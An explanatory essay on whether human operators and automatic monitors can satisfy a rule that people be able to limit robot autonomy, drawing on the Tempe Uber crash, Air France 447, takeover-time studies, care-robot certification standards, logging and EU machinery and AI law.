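### Whether a monitor satisfies a rule about operators

Just before its rule about operators, the Roadmap asks for systems to control the autonomy of robots. A monitor with a fallback is clearly such a system, but it is less clear whether it also satisfies the operator rule, and there are arguments on both sides.

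The argument for counting a monitor as operator control is that the rule is meant to prevent harm from behaviour that nobody can guarantee, and a monitor can do this in 50 milliseconds, when a person would need a second or more. People also exercise control when they set limits in advance. The infection-control nurse who closes wards on a robot's map each morning has restricted the robot, even though software enforces the restriction while the nurse is elsewhere. If the rule required a person to act at the moment of danger, it would exclude the protection that works best against fast failures.

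The case against automatic limits is that a monitor acts only on dangers its designers anticipated and its sensors can detect, whereas the Roadmap is concerned with behaviour that designers cannot predict. An operator who smells burning or notices that a visitor is frightened has a reason to restrict the robot, but the monitor may have no threshold for it. Run-time assurance can also restrict people, because ASTM allows a human to take the role of the complex function, in which case the monitor overrules that person.

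The second argument is stronger where the manufacturer has sealed the monitor, and the first is stronger where operators can adjust it. A monitor satisfies the rule if the operator can tighten its limits, trigger the fallback by hand and keep the robot in the fallback until someone has found the cause. The operator doesn't need to be able to loosen the limits, because the rule is only about restriction.

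ASTM also allows a human to be the recovery function, with the monitor alerting a person instead of starting an automatic fallback. This would satisfy the wording of the rule most directly, but the monitor would have to allow for the time the person needs to respond. If that is 5 seconds rather than 0.1, the monitor has to send the alert when the robot is 5.55 metres from the edge of the staircase instead of 0.65. In many hospital corridors, it would send an alert every time the robot passed the stairs.

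## Whether operators can do what the rule asks

When a monitor alerts a person instead of braking by itself, the robot's safety depends on what that person does in the next few seconds. The 2006 rule relies on people more generally, and it makes robots safer only if four premises are true:

1. Someone can notice in time that the robot's behaviour is no longer guaranteed.
2. That person has the means to restrict it.
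3. The robot is safer once restricted.
4. The operator's judgement removes more errors than it adds.

All four may be true in one workplace and false in another. Most of the evidence comes from cars, aircraft, power stations and public offices, so some of it may not apply to a robot in a hospital corridor.

### Noticing in time

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a person steps in when something goes wrong. Bainbridge concluded from vigilance experiments that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

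If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more information into account, even an attentive operator can't check each decision as it happens. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

The obvious remedy is an alarm, and Bainbridge agreed that audible automatic alarms should monitor for rare faults. But someone has to notice if the alarm itself fails, and people stop checking equipment that has worked well for a long time. They also need time to respond to an alarm.

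Researchers have measured this response time mostly in cars that drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 such studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. On average, drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over in the same experiment, and when the car alerted them by sound or vibration. Holding a device or doing a visual task slowed them down. Age had no consistent effect.

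The average and the spread of takeover times were also highly correlated. Suppose drivers need 3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and looking at a phone doubles both figures. A driver two standard deviations slower than average then needs 12 seconds instead of 6. At 100 kilometres per hour, the car travels 333 metres in 12 seconds. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. A warning time based on the average therefore leaves too little time for the drivers most likely to crash.

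Martens and Zhang add that the analysis covered how quickly people took over, not how well. A driver who takes the wheel within one second may still swerve into the next lane. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) addresses this by separately measuring reaction time, drivers' own ratings and the objective quality of the takeover in nine simulated scenarios, which combine three traffic densities with three other tasks.

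Experiments probably overstate how well people take over from automation. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), participants in a Delft simulator did a memory task while the car drove at 100 kilometres per hour. The request to take over came at a random moment 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started, and each participant experienced nine takeovers. Participants could soon learn to expect a request within a minute, whereas a technician whose robots have not needed help for months has no such expectation.

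### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with a safety driver at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The timeline below follows the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

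| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as an unknown object, a vehicle or a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent and starts a one-second delay, without an alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
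| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the driver steers | Turns the wheel |

The car hit the woman at 63 kilometres per hour. When the alert sounded, it was less than 4 metres from her.

The software discarded an object's previous positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it never predicted the pedestrian's path correctly. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. During that second, the software would check the hazard or the driver would take over. If the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the car would only slow gradually.

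Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed below 16 kilometres per hour in the other three.

The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The driver looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the woman and start reacting, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

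The NTSB described the driver's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning that people monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. This driver had completed the same route 73 times with the software in control. The distraction may therefore be a reason to doubt the premise about noticing, and not only this driver's conduct.

Uber did little to counter this. About five months before the crash, it reduced the crew from two people to one. It had cameras facing its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings. In the reviews it did between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 drivers breaking its rule against using phones. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings. The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor both the road and the software as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight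 and protection against complacency as contributing factors.

The crash is strong evidence against relying on a bored person to notice a sudden danger, but much weaker evidence against the 2006 rule, which applies as soon as correct behaviour is not guaranteed. Uber trained its drivers to handle jaywalkers, and they met jaywalkers routinely. Anyone who knew this and how the software predicted pedestrians' paths could have recognised at a desk, weeks before the crash, that correct behaviour was not guaranteed.

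That person could have lowered the car's top speed. Uber did so after the crash, when it resumed testing at no more than 40 kilometres per hour instead of 72. At the braking rate police measured on that road, the lower speed reduces the braking distance from about 22 metres to 7.

### Having the means to act

In Tempe, the driver could take control by braking, steering or accelerating. Other operators have had controls but not the information to use them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator. Operators inferred it from another tank and were misled because that tank stayed full.

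Operators' control inputs can also conflict. During the emergency on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009, one pilot pulled back on his stick while another pushed forward on his. Neither could feel the other's inputs through the controls.

An operator also needs skill, which automation erodes. Bainbridge observed that experienced plant operators change a process smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct repeatedly. People lose this skill if they don't practise, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer run the process may perform like a novice when taking over. Operators also take over when something unusual is happening, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

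Operators also need time to understand the current situation. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A remote employee who takes over a home robot's arms in the middle of a chore has no such preparation.

These are serious objections to a rule that requires people to take over, but the 2006 rule requires only that they can limit the robot, which is usually much easier. A technician can halve a delivery robot's speed or close a ward to it without being able to steer it. Practice still matters, because someone who has never used the speed setting may not find it in time. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical.

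### Whether the restricted robot is safer

Flight 447 is also a reason to doubt that reducing autonomy makes a system safer. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot could no longer work. The aircraft switched to a mode that gave the pilots more control and removed the computer's protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The aircraft crashed 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

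The warnings made recovery harder. According to Elish, the stall warning stopped when the nose was so high that the computer rejected the readings as invalid. It started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to cause the problem.

In Tempe, reducing autonomy would have added protection, because switching to manual control would have turned Volvo's emergency braking back on. Whether a restriction helps depends on which protections it adds or removes. Designers have to assess each restriction separately, including stopping, which is not always safe.

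Requiring approval for each action can instead give the operator too much to do. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. A supervisor who has to approve every grasp by five robots may have no attention left for a spill on the floor.

A lower speed or a smaller working area usually preserves the robot's other protections and adds little work. These limits are the most likely to make a robot safer, as long as someone has tested the robot with them in place, but a slow robot may still block an emergency exit.

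### Whether operators remove more errors than they add

Operators can make a situation worse even with working controls. At Three Mile Island, backup pumps started automatically to cool the reactor. The operators shut them off because they wrongly believed there was too much water in the system.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 policy documents on human oversight of algorithms in settings such as courts and welfare agencies. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some emphasise human discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that there was little evidence for any of these approaches, and that most research suggests people can't reliably do the oversight the policies require.

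One reason is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. People may fail to act because the machine gave no alert, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Explanations of an algorithm's output don't reliably help, and can make people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

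People also reject good advice. American judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release defendants before trial and detained them. Detention may seem cautious to the judge, but it harms the defendant. Robot operators could have a similar incentive to be too cautious. A nurse who keeps holding a delivery robot back is unlikely to be responsible for a collision, but a patient may wait longer for medicine.

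Green cites an evaluation that favours operators, in which staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Most of Green's other evidence is about predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit a crime. A technician can often see that a robot is about to hit a trolley, so Green's findings apply better to a robot's hidden judgements, such as whether a patient is asleep, than to its visible movements.

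Whether supervision is worthwhile also depends on what a mistake costs. Let p be the share of a robot's actions that would cause harm, c the share of these that the operator prevents, and f the share of harmless actions that the operator restricts needlessly. If H is the harm prevented each time and C the cost of a needless restriction, the operator does more good than harm when

p × c × H > (1 − p) × f × C

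Suppose one action in 1,000 would cause harm, and the operator prevents half of the harmful actions but also restricts 5% of the harmless ones. The operator then does more good than harm only if H is more than about 100 times as large as C. That condition is easily met if a needless restriction delays a delivery by a minute and a harmful action would injure someone. But if the operator intervenes by grabbing the controls, a needless intervention may itself injure someone. C could then be almost as large as H, and the same operator would do more harm than good.

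### Who takes the blame

An operator who can't prevent accidents may still be useful to an organisation as someone to blame. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In this case the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation rather than the person.

After Three Mile Island, the press blamed human error in headlines, although managers had ignored recurring filter problems and the control room gave operators poor information. Days after the Tempe crash, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

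The Tempe crash fits Elish's argument only in part. Elish wrote before the final accident report, when it was still possible that the driver had been looking at the car's own touchscreen. The NTSB found that the driver wasn't using the touchscreen before the crash and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. It is fair to hold the driver partly responsible, but not to treat the driver as the only cause, since Uber had designed the one-second delay, removed the second crew member and left the recordings unwatched.

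Elish doesn't claim that every automated system has a moral crumple zone. When the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. By then, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish's argument is also mainly about public perception, not legal liability.

The 2006 rule could create a moral crumple zone if an organisation applies it carelessly. A hospital might appoint one technician as the operator of 40 robots, give them a stop button, and then blame them for a collision. Green warns that oversight policies can shift accountability in this way from leaders and vendors to front-line staff. Such policies can also make people feel safe adopting a system that nobody should use. Giving an operator responsibility without the information or time to act may therefore be worse than having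 no operator, because it discourages managers from fixing the robot.

### Where supervision works

Supervision works best when hazards develop slowly. Bainbridge considered manual shutdown practical if operators can leave the process alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advised against building the process.

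If worn brakes increase a delivery robot's stopping distance by 2 millimetres each working day, and the robot has 10 centimetres to spare, the hospital has 50 working days, or ten weekly checks, to find the problem. Even if the technician has only a 50% chance of noticing it at each check, the chance of missing it all ten times is about one in a thousand, whereas the Tempe driver had a single opportunity that lasted a few seconds.

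This calculation treats the checks as independent, which they may not be. A technician who is convinced the brakes are fine may copy down the numbers ten times without reading them. The display should therefore show the measured distance next to the permitted one and sound an alarm when the margin gets small.

Displays should also reveal problems that automatic control masks. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can compensate for a fault so well that nobody notices until the fault can no longer be controlled. If a wheel is failing, for example, the software may keep the robot on a straight path by steering slightly to the other side. A display of the robot's position would look normal, but a display of its steering corrections would reveal the fault early.

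Staff need to practise for faults that nobody has predicted. No simulator can include these, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies rather than fixed responses. A technician could learn to slow a robot first and look for the cause afterwards. Operators may need the most training on robots that rarely need their help, because they get so little practice at work.

Some jobs still require constant watching, such as testing unfinished software on a public road. After the crash, Uber went back to putting two people in each test car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also added a camera system that alerted drivers who looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. These measures make supervision more reliable but much more expensive, so few companies would accept them for an ordinary delivery robot.

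### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Robotaxis challenge the rule because they carry passengers with no operator on board. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, published a study in 2025 covering 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel. Its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than the company's benchmark for human drivers on comparable roads. If the cars are that safe on their own, a person ready to take the wheel might cause more crashes than they prevent.

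The study is good evidence that a driverless car can be safer than one with a driver. It doesn't test whether the same car would be even safer with a supervisor. It also covers only one company, in the places and conditions where that company chose to operate. Those choices restrict the cars' autonomy, and the people who made them had time to consider the evidence.

Robotaxi companies also employ remote assistants. An assistant typically provides information the car requests, such as whether a road is closed, while the car keeps control of its steering and brakes. This works when the car can wait safely for a reply, but not when it must avoid a pedestrian, because the assistant could not understand the scene in time.

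Staffing determines how long cars wait for help. Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, said in 2023 that its cars received remote help 2–4% of the time and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Suppose each car needs help 3% of the time, independently of the others. With one assistant for 20 cars, two or more cars will need help at once 12% of the time. If ten assistants share 200 cars, more than ten cars will need help at once only 4% of the time, so sharing assistants makes shortages less common at the same cost.

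Requests are not always independent, though. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat the affected junctions as four-way stops, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff for confirmation first. So many requests arrived at once that some cars waited too long and added to the congestion. A company that staffs for an average day will be short of people when an event affects the whole fleet.

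Cruise's most serious crash happened in San Francisco in October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over. A person in the car would probably have realised that she might be underneath, but a remote assistant would have had only seconds to find out. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and the company then stopped its driverless service across the country. These measures prevented the same fault from injuring anyone else.

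### Which versions of the rule survive

The 2006 wording doesn't specify when the operator acts or how much they have to do, so it covers several arrangements. The evidence supports some of these much better than others.

| What the operator does | Does it work? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Watches constantly and rescues the robot at the last second | Rarely | Intensive staffing, and automatic protection as well |
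| Takes over when the robot asks | Only if the robot can wait safely | Recent practice and enough staff |
| Watches for slow changes and tightens limits | Yes | Good displays and regular checks |
| Restricts the robot in advance when evidence is missing | Yes | Authority, and knowledge of what the evidence covers |
| Restricts or withdraws a whole fleet after an incident | Yes, but only against repeated harm | Prompt reports and someone free to act on them |

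An organisation should still have to show that its own operators can do the job. Green proposes this for government algorithms, and would assume that human oversight is ineffective until an agency proves otherwise. The agency would first have to explain in writing why it should use the algorithm at all, and include evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or a democratically accountable body would then have to approve the plan.

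Public approval makes sense for robots in a city hospital but less sense for those in a private warehouse. The demand for evidence applies to both. Green recommends testing oversight first with ordinary people in a laboratory, then with the staff who will do the work, and monitoring it once the system is in use.

A hospital could stage harmless faults without warning, such as a robot that drifts slightly off its route, and record whether the technician restricts it in time. If technicians handle 59 staged faults without a miss, the hospital can be 95% confident that they would handle at least 95% of similar ones. Staging all 59 in a week would give misleading results, because the technicians would expect them. Bainbridge also warned that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially makes it fail more often. At one fault a week, the test takes more than a year, so the hospital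 should start with a low speed limit and raise it only as the results come in.

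## From recommendation to requirement, test and certificate

A hospital that stages 59 faults learns whether its technicians can restrict its robots, but a manufacturer that sells the same robot to hundreds of hospitals and care homes needs evidence that people outside the company will accept. It usually gets this evidence by building the robot to a standard and paying an outside body to confirm that it complies. The 2006 rule is too vague to certify against, so someone first has to turn it into requirements an assessor can check, and each step towards a certificate makes the rule more precise but leaves part of it out.

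### A care robot from principle to certificate

Suppose a care home has a robot that walks residents to the bathroom at night. The resident holds the robot's arm, and the robot sets the pace, normally 0.6 metres per second. A learned model estimates from camera images how steady the resident is, and the robot slows down for anyone who looks unsteady. Nobody can guarantee that the estimate is accurate in dim light, so under the 2006 rule the night nurse should be able to limit the robot's autonomy.

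One hazard is that a resident stops suddenly and the robot pulls them over. The designers assume that residents stay upright if the arm moves no more than 20 centimetres after they stop. If the robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 36 centimetres to stop from its normal speed and 13.5 centimetres from half that speed. The designers therefore add a slow mode.

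| Step | What the team produces | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Operators can limit the robot when its behaviour is not guaranteed | Nothing yet |
| Hazard | The robot pulls over a resident who stops suddenly | Hazards nobody thought of |
| Requirement | In slow mode, speed falls to 0.3 metres per second within one second and stays there until a nurse lifts the limit | Other limits a nurse may want, such as keeping the robot out of one room |
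| Design feature | A switch on a handset, and a limiter in the motor electronics | Whether the nurse carries the handset |
| Test | 299 switches to slow mode without a failure | Whether nurses know when to use it |
| Record | A log of each command and the speed that followed | Why the nurse acted, or failed to |
| Certificate | A statement that this model meets the requirement | The assumptions behind the requirement, unless the buyer looks them up |

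The test is good but limited. If slow mode worked only 99% of the time, the chance of 299 successes in a row would be just under 5%. The testers should include cases where the learned model commands full speed, since the limiter matters most then.

But such tests wouldn't expose a mistake in the 20-centimetre figure, however many were run. A very frail resident might fall after 10, and the robot could pull them over in slow mode while still meeting its requirement. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous environments, recommends making each requirement traceable through design and development into the deployed system. Traceability would let an investigator work back from the log to the 20 centimetres and correct the figure for every robot of that model, though it wouldn't prevent the first fall.

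### BS 8611 and the comparison with a human

BS 8611, the British guide to the ethical design of robots, is most useful at the start of this chain. It recommends that designers look for ethical hazards, which BSI (2023) describes as broader than physical hazards because they include psychological and social ones. An ordinary safety assessment could miss the risk that the care robot might humiliate a resident who would rather have a person's help in the bathroom, or give managers a reason to cut the night staff.

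The guide contains a table of hazards, with a risk, a mitigation, a comment and a method of verification for each. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), an article on the trade site MachineBuilding.net, reproduces the row about robots that trust a human inappropriately. The risk is "malign or inadequate human control", and the mitigation is a model of appropriate human control. Designers should also make sure the robot can reach a safe state with respect to its other tasks. The suggested verification methods are software verification and expert guidance.

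The 2006 rule protects people from the robot by giving an operator power over it, and that row adds protection from whoever has that power. The care robot needs both protections, because a confused resident who finds the handset shouldn't be able to switch slow mode off. But a tester can't measure whether control is "appropriate", so the team still has to write its own requirement.

BS 8611 sorts what a robot learns into three classes: environmental, performance enhancement and strategy. Robots that leave the factory identical may learn different things and then pose different risks, so designers and operators should have the means to identify such changes in each robot. The night nurse could then see that one of two robots has learned to set off faster after months with brisk walkers, and restrict only that robot. Someone still has to decide how much a robot's behaviour can change through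 learning before the guarantee no longer holds.

The guide's general benchmark is that a robot should pose no more ethical risk than a human operator performing the same action. A care home could check this for falls. Suppose residents fall on one in every 2,000 walks with a carer. The robot would need to complete about 6,000 walks without a fall to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher, which would take 300 nights at 20 walks a night. Humiliation is much harder to compare, because nobody counts how often carers cause it.

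The benchmark should also account for what the human operator offers. A nurse can tell a carer to go slowly tonight or to leave a particular resident to someone else. A robot that can't take such instructions is a poor substitute for the carer, even if its rate of falls is the same. Comparing only average outcomes would miss the ability to take instructions, which is what the 2006 rule is about.

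No manufacturer can obtain a certificate for meeting the benchmark. The foreword to the 2016 edition of BS 8611 states that the standard is guidance, that nobody should quote it as a specification and that nobody can claim compliance with it. The 2023 revision updated the table of hazards and two other clauses. BSI still describes the standard as guidance, which suggests that compliance claims are still ruled out, although BSI's summary does not mention them.

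### What the certifiable standards cover

ISO 13482 sets safety requirements that an assessor can check. The 2014 edition covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servants, physical assistants and person carriers. ISO has since been revising it to cover service robots more widely. In 2014, Panasonic's Resyone, a care bed that partly detaches to form a wheelchair, was among the first products certified to the standard. The bed makes few decisions by itself, so its certification is weak evidence of how well the standard works for a robot that makes many.

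The standard does address wrong autonomous decisions, however. A designer can make the decision more reliable or limit the effect of a wrong one. Slow mode limits the effect, since misjudging the resident's balance matters less at 0.3 metres per second. The 2006 rule rests on similar reasoning, but here the designer can impose the limit permanently and give the operator no say in it.

UL 3300, from the American safety organisation UL, covers consumer and commercial robots that serve, inform, teach or entertain people. It deals with hazards such as electric shock, fire and injury from moving parts. These are dangers in a care home, where a robot may charge overnight beside people who can't get out of bed unaided, but electrical safety doesn't prevent a robot from walking too fast.

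UL 4600 covers autonomous products, mainly vehicles, that operate without a human supervisor. The developer writes a safety case, and an independent assessor checks whether its argument is complete and supported by the evidence. The standard does not set a maximum failure rate or prescribe a technology. This makes it adaptable, but two conforming products may have very different safety records.

Its most useful feature for the 2006 rule is the safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold that shows when a claim in the safety case no longer holds. The care robot's safety case might include the claim that the model misjudges a resident's balance on fewer than one walk in 500. If nurses report three misjudgements in 500 walks, that part of the case has failed, and the home should switch the robot to slow mode until the manufacturer has explained why. This gives the operator a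 definite sign that behaviour is no longer guaranteed, which the 2006 wording doesn't provide.

The IEEE's CertifAIEd programme certifies ethical qualities of AI systems. Its criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An assessor might examine whether the balance model works as well for residents with dark skin as for residents with light skin, or who can see the camera images. Both questions matter to a care home, but the certificate does not cover physical safety, so it is not evidence that slow mode works.

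### Certifying autonomy in layers

In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020), Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues reviewed standards for robots, medical equipment, cars, railways and aircraft, and found autonomy "conspicuously absent" from most of them. They named BS 8611 and the IEEE's ethics standards, then in draft, as recent exceptions. UL 4600, the ISO/IEC specification on controllability and IEEE 7009 on fail-safe design have all appeared since, narrowing the gap.

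Part of the problem is how assessors treat uncertainty. Fisher and colleagues observe that current approaches often assume that a system's hazards are finite, can be identified in advance and stay the same throughout its life. If a robot learns in use, its hazards can change even if its designers correctly identified all the original ones.

Another difficulty is that standards for conventional machines leave much of the operator's job unwritten, because their writers expect a trained pilot or driver to behave professionally. When software does part of the job, someone has to specify what professional behaviour means. A carer who feels a resident's grip tighten slows down without being told to, but a robot does so only if its developers programmed or trained it to.

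Fisher and colleagues therefore divide an autonomous system into three layers, which engineers can examine by different methods:

- The reactions layer responds directly to the surroundings, as an autopilot does. In the care robot, it keeps the arm steady when the resident leans on it.
- The rules layer follows explicit rules, such as the rules of the air. Here it keeps to the speed limit in slow mode.
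- The principles layer deals with situations the rules don't cover, or in which the system may have to break one. The equivalent for pilots is airmanship.

The 2006 rule belongs mainly in the middle layer, which suits model checking. A model checker explores every state that a model of the system can reach and lists the steps leading to any violation it finds. It might find that a nurse selects slow mode, the battery runs low, and the robot switches to a "return to charger" mode with the normal speed limit while a resident is still holding on to it. Physical testers could easily miss that sequence, and model checking would also miss it if the model left out the charger mode.

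The principles layer is a harder problem because it can override the rules. If a fire alarm sounds, for example, walking a resident 30 metres takes 100 seconds in slow mode and 50 seconds at normal speed. Fisher and colleagues ask which rules are hard constraints and when a system may break the others, but leave the answers to those who specify the system. The safest default is still to let only a person lift an operator's limit, because the nurse imposed it when the robot's judgement was in doubt.

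Fisher and colleagues propose identifying further requirements by starting from how people qualify for the same work. Developers would look at what a licence tests, what it takes for granted, which laws apply and when someone may justifiably depart from them, and what the equipment's designers assumed about its user. A course for carers may test how to support someone who is standing up. It probably doesn't test whether the carer can tell that a resident is frightened, because most adults can. For the robot, that ability needs its own requirement and test. A written exam would be useless, since software can memorise the answers without being able to apply them.

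They also want specifications to state how busy a system will be. An air traffic control system could avoid every collision by grounding all aircraft. Similarly, the care robot could meet any limit on falls by never walking with anyone, so its specification should include a minimum service, such as reaching 95% of residents within five minutes of a call.

### Logs as evidence

Unlike a test or a certificate, a log continues to produce evidence after the robot is delivered. The 2006 Roadmap recommended a black-box recorder for robots. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box", which would continuously record a robot's sensor data and relevant internal states so that investigators could find out why it acted as it did.

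IEEE 7001, published in 2022, covers transparency more generally. It defines measurable levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, separately for groups such as users, bystanders, certifiers and accident investigators. At a middle level, a user can ask the robot why it has just done something, and at a higher level, what it would do in a given situation. Investigators need recorded data. A buyer can use the standard to specify a level for each group, but the standard does not make the highest level compulsory. A high level of transparency also does not ensure that the robot behaves safely.

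To show whether the 2006 rule worked on a particular night, the care robot's log would need at least the time of each restriction, who imposed it, which software version was running, and when the speed changed. It should also include the model's estimates of the resident's balance. An investigator could then tell whether the nurse acted late or the limiter responded late.

Such data take up little space. Fifty values of 4 bytes each, recorded 20 times a second, come to about 126 gigabytes a year. Video at 2 megabits per second would take nearly 8 terabytes, and would show residents on their way to the bathroom. But without video, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the model's estimate was wrong. A reasonable compromise is to overwrite the video every few minutes and keep it only after a fall or a restriction, with the residents' consent.

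Even a complete log records only what happened. Fisher and colleagues discuss certifying a system by deriving a model of its behaviour from records of real operation, but they note that this approach proves nothing about situations that have not yet occurred. For example, a year of logs from well-lit corridors is little help in deciding whether to lift slow mode during a power cut.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal effect in the EU

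Many EU product laws set broad requirements and leave the technical detail to standards. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal as a harmonised standard. A manufacturer who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Manufacturers may choose another method, but they must then show that it meets those requirements.

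Two EU laws are close to the 2006 rule. One is Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, intervene, and halt it in a safe state. Oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. The article requires the means of oversight whenever the system is in use, whereas the 2006 rule applies only when a robot's behaviour cannot be guaranteed.

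Under the Machinery Regulation, it must be possible to correct machinery with self-evolving behaviour at all times to keep it safe, and the machinery must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. Manufacturers must also enable it to record data on safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. Autonomous mobile machinery must have a supervisory function that alerts a remote supervisor to dangerous situations, and must not run when this function is inactive.

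The supervisor may use the supervisory function only to stop or start the machine or to send it to a safe position and state. The night nurse could use it to halt the care robot from the nurses' station but not to halve its speed, even though slowing down would be safer than stopping for a resident who is leaning on the robot. The manufacturer would have to provide slow mode as a separate control. The 2006 recommendation, though vague, goes further than the law on this point.

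In July 2026 the EU changed how the AI Act applies to machinery. Originally, AI in machinery would have had to meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. According to a UK government memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly, the amendment moves machinery to another part of the Act, so that those requirements will apply through the Machinery Regulation instead. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), the Commission must adopt further legislation to add them. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) explains that only machinery was moved in this way, while medical devices and toys stay under the AI Act.

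Two identical care robots could therefore fall under different rules. If the manufacturer sells one to accompany residents at night, it is a machine, and its oversight rules depend on legislation the Commission has yet to adopt. If the manufacturer sells the other for stroke rehabilitation, it is probably a medical device, and Article 14 can apply directly to its AI.

The dates below come from the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Northern Ireland Assembly, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

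| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk obligations apply to the stand-alone uses listed in its Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | They apply to AI covered by the product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices |

Legislators postponed the last two dates mainly because the standards were late. Caroli (2026) writes in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* that the obligations would otherwise have applied before the relevant standards were finished. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one of them, EN 18229-1, which covers human oversight, logging and transparency. In May 2026, Mondaq did not expect the full set before late 2026. Even a finished standard gives no presumption of conformity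 until the Commission cites it.

The position for machines is similar. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that harmonised standards on AI under that regulation are not yet available. In the meantime, manufacturers should be free to use those written for the AI Act, where they cover the same requirements. This is sensible, but it won't help until the AI Act's own standards are ready.

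A company that wants to sell the care robot in early 2027 will therefore have to meet binding requirements without a harmonised AI standard to follow. It can use ISO 13482 for much of the mechanical safety and write its own argument for slow mode. If a self-evolving model performs a safety function, as the balance model might, the company can't declare conformity itself and needs an assessment by an outside organisation, called a notified body. It is debatable whether a model that stops learning at the factory counts as "self-evolving", and a manufacturer has a reason to argue that it doesn't, since it could then avoid the outside assessment.

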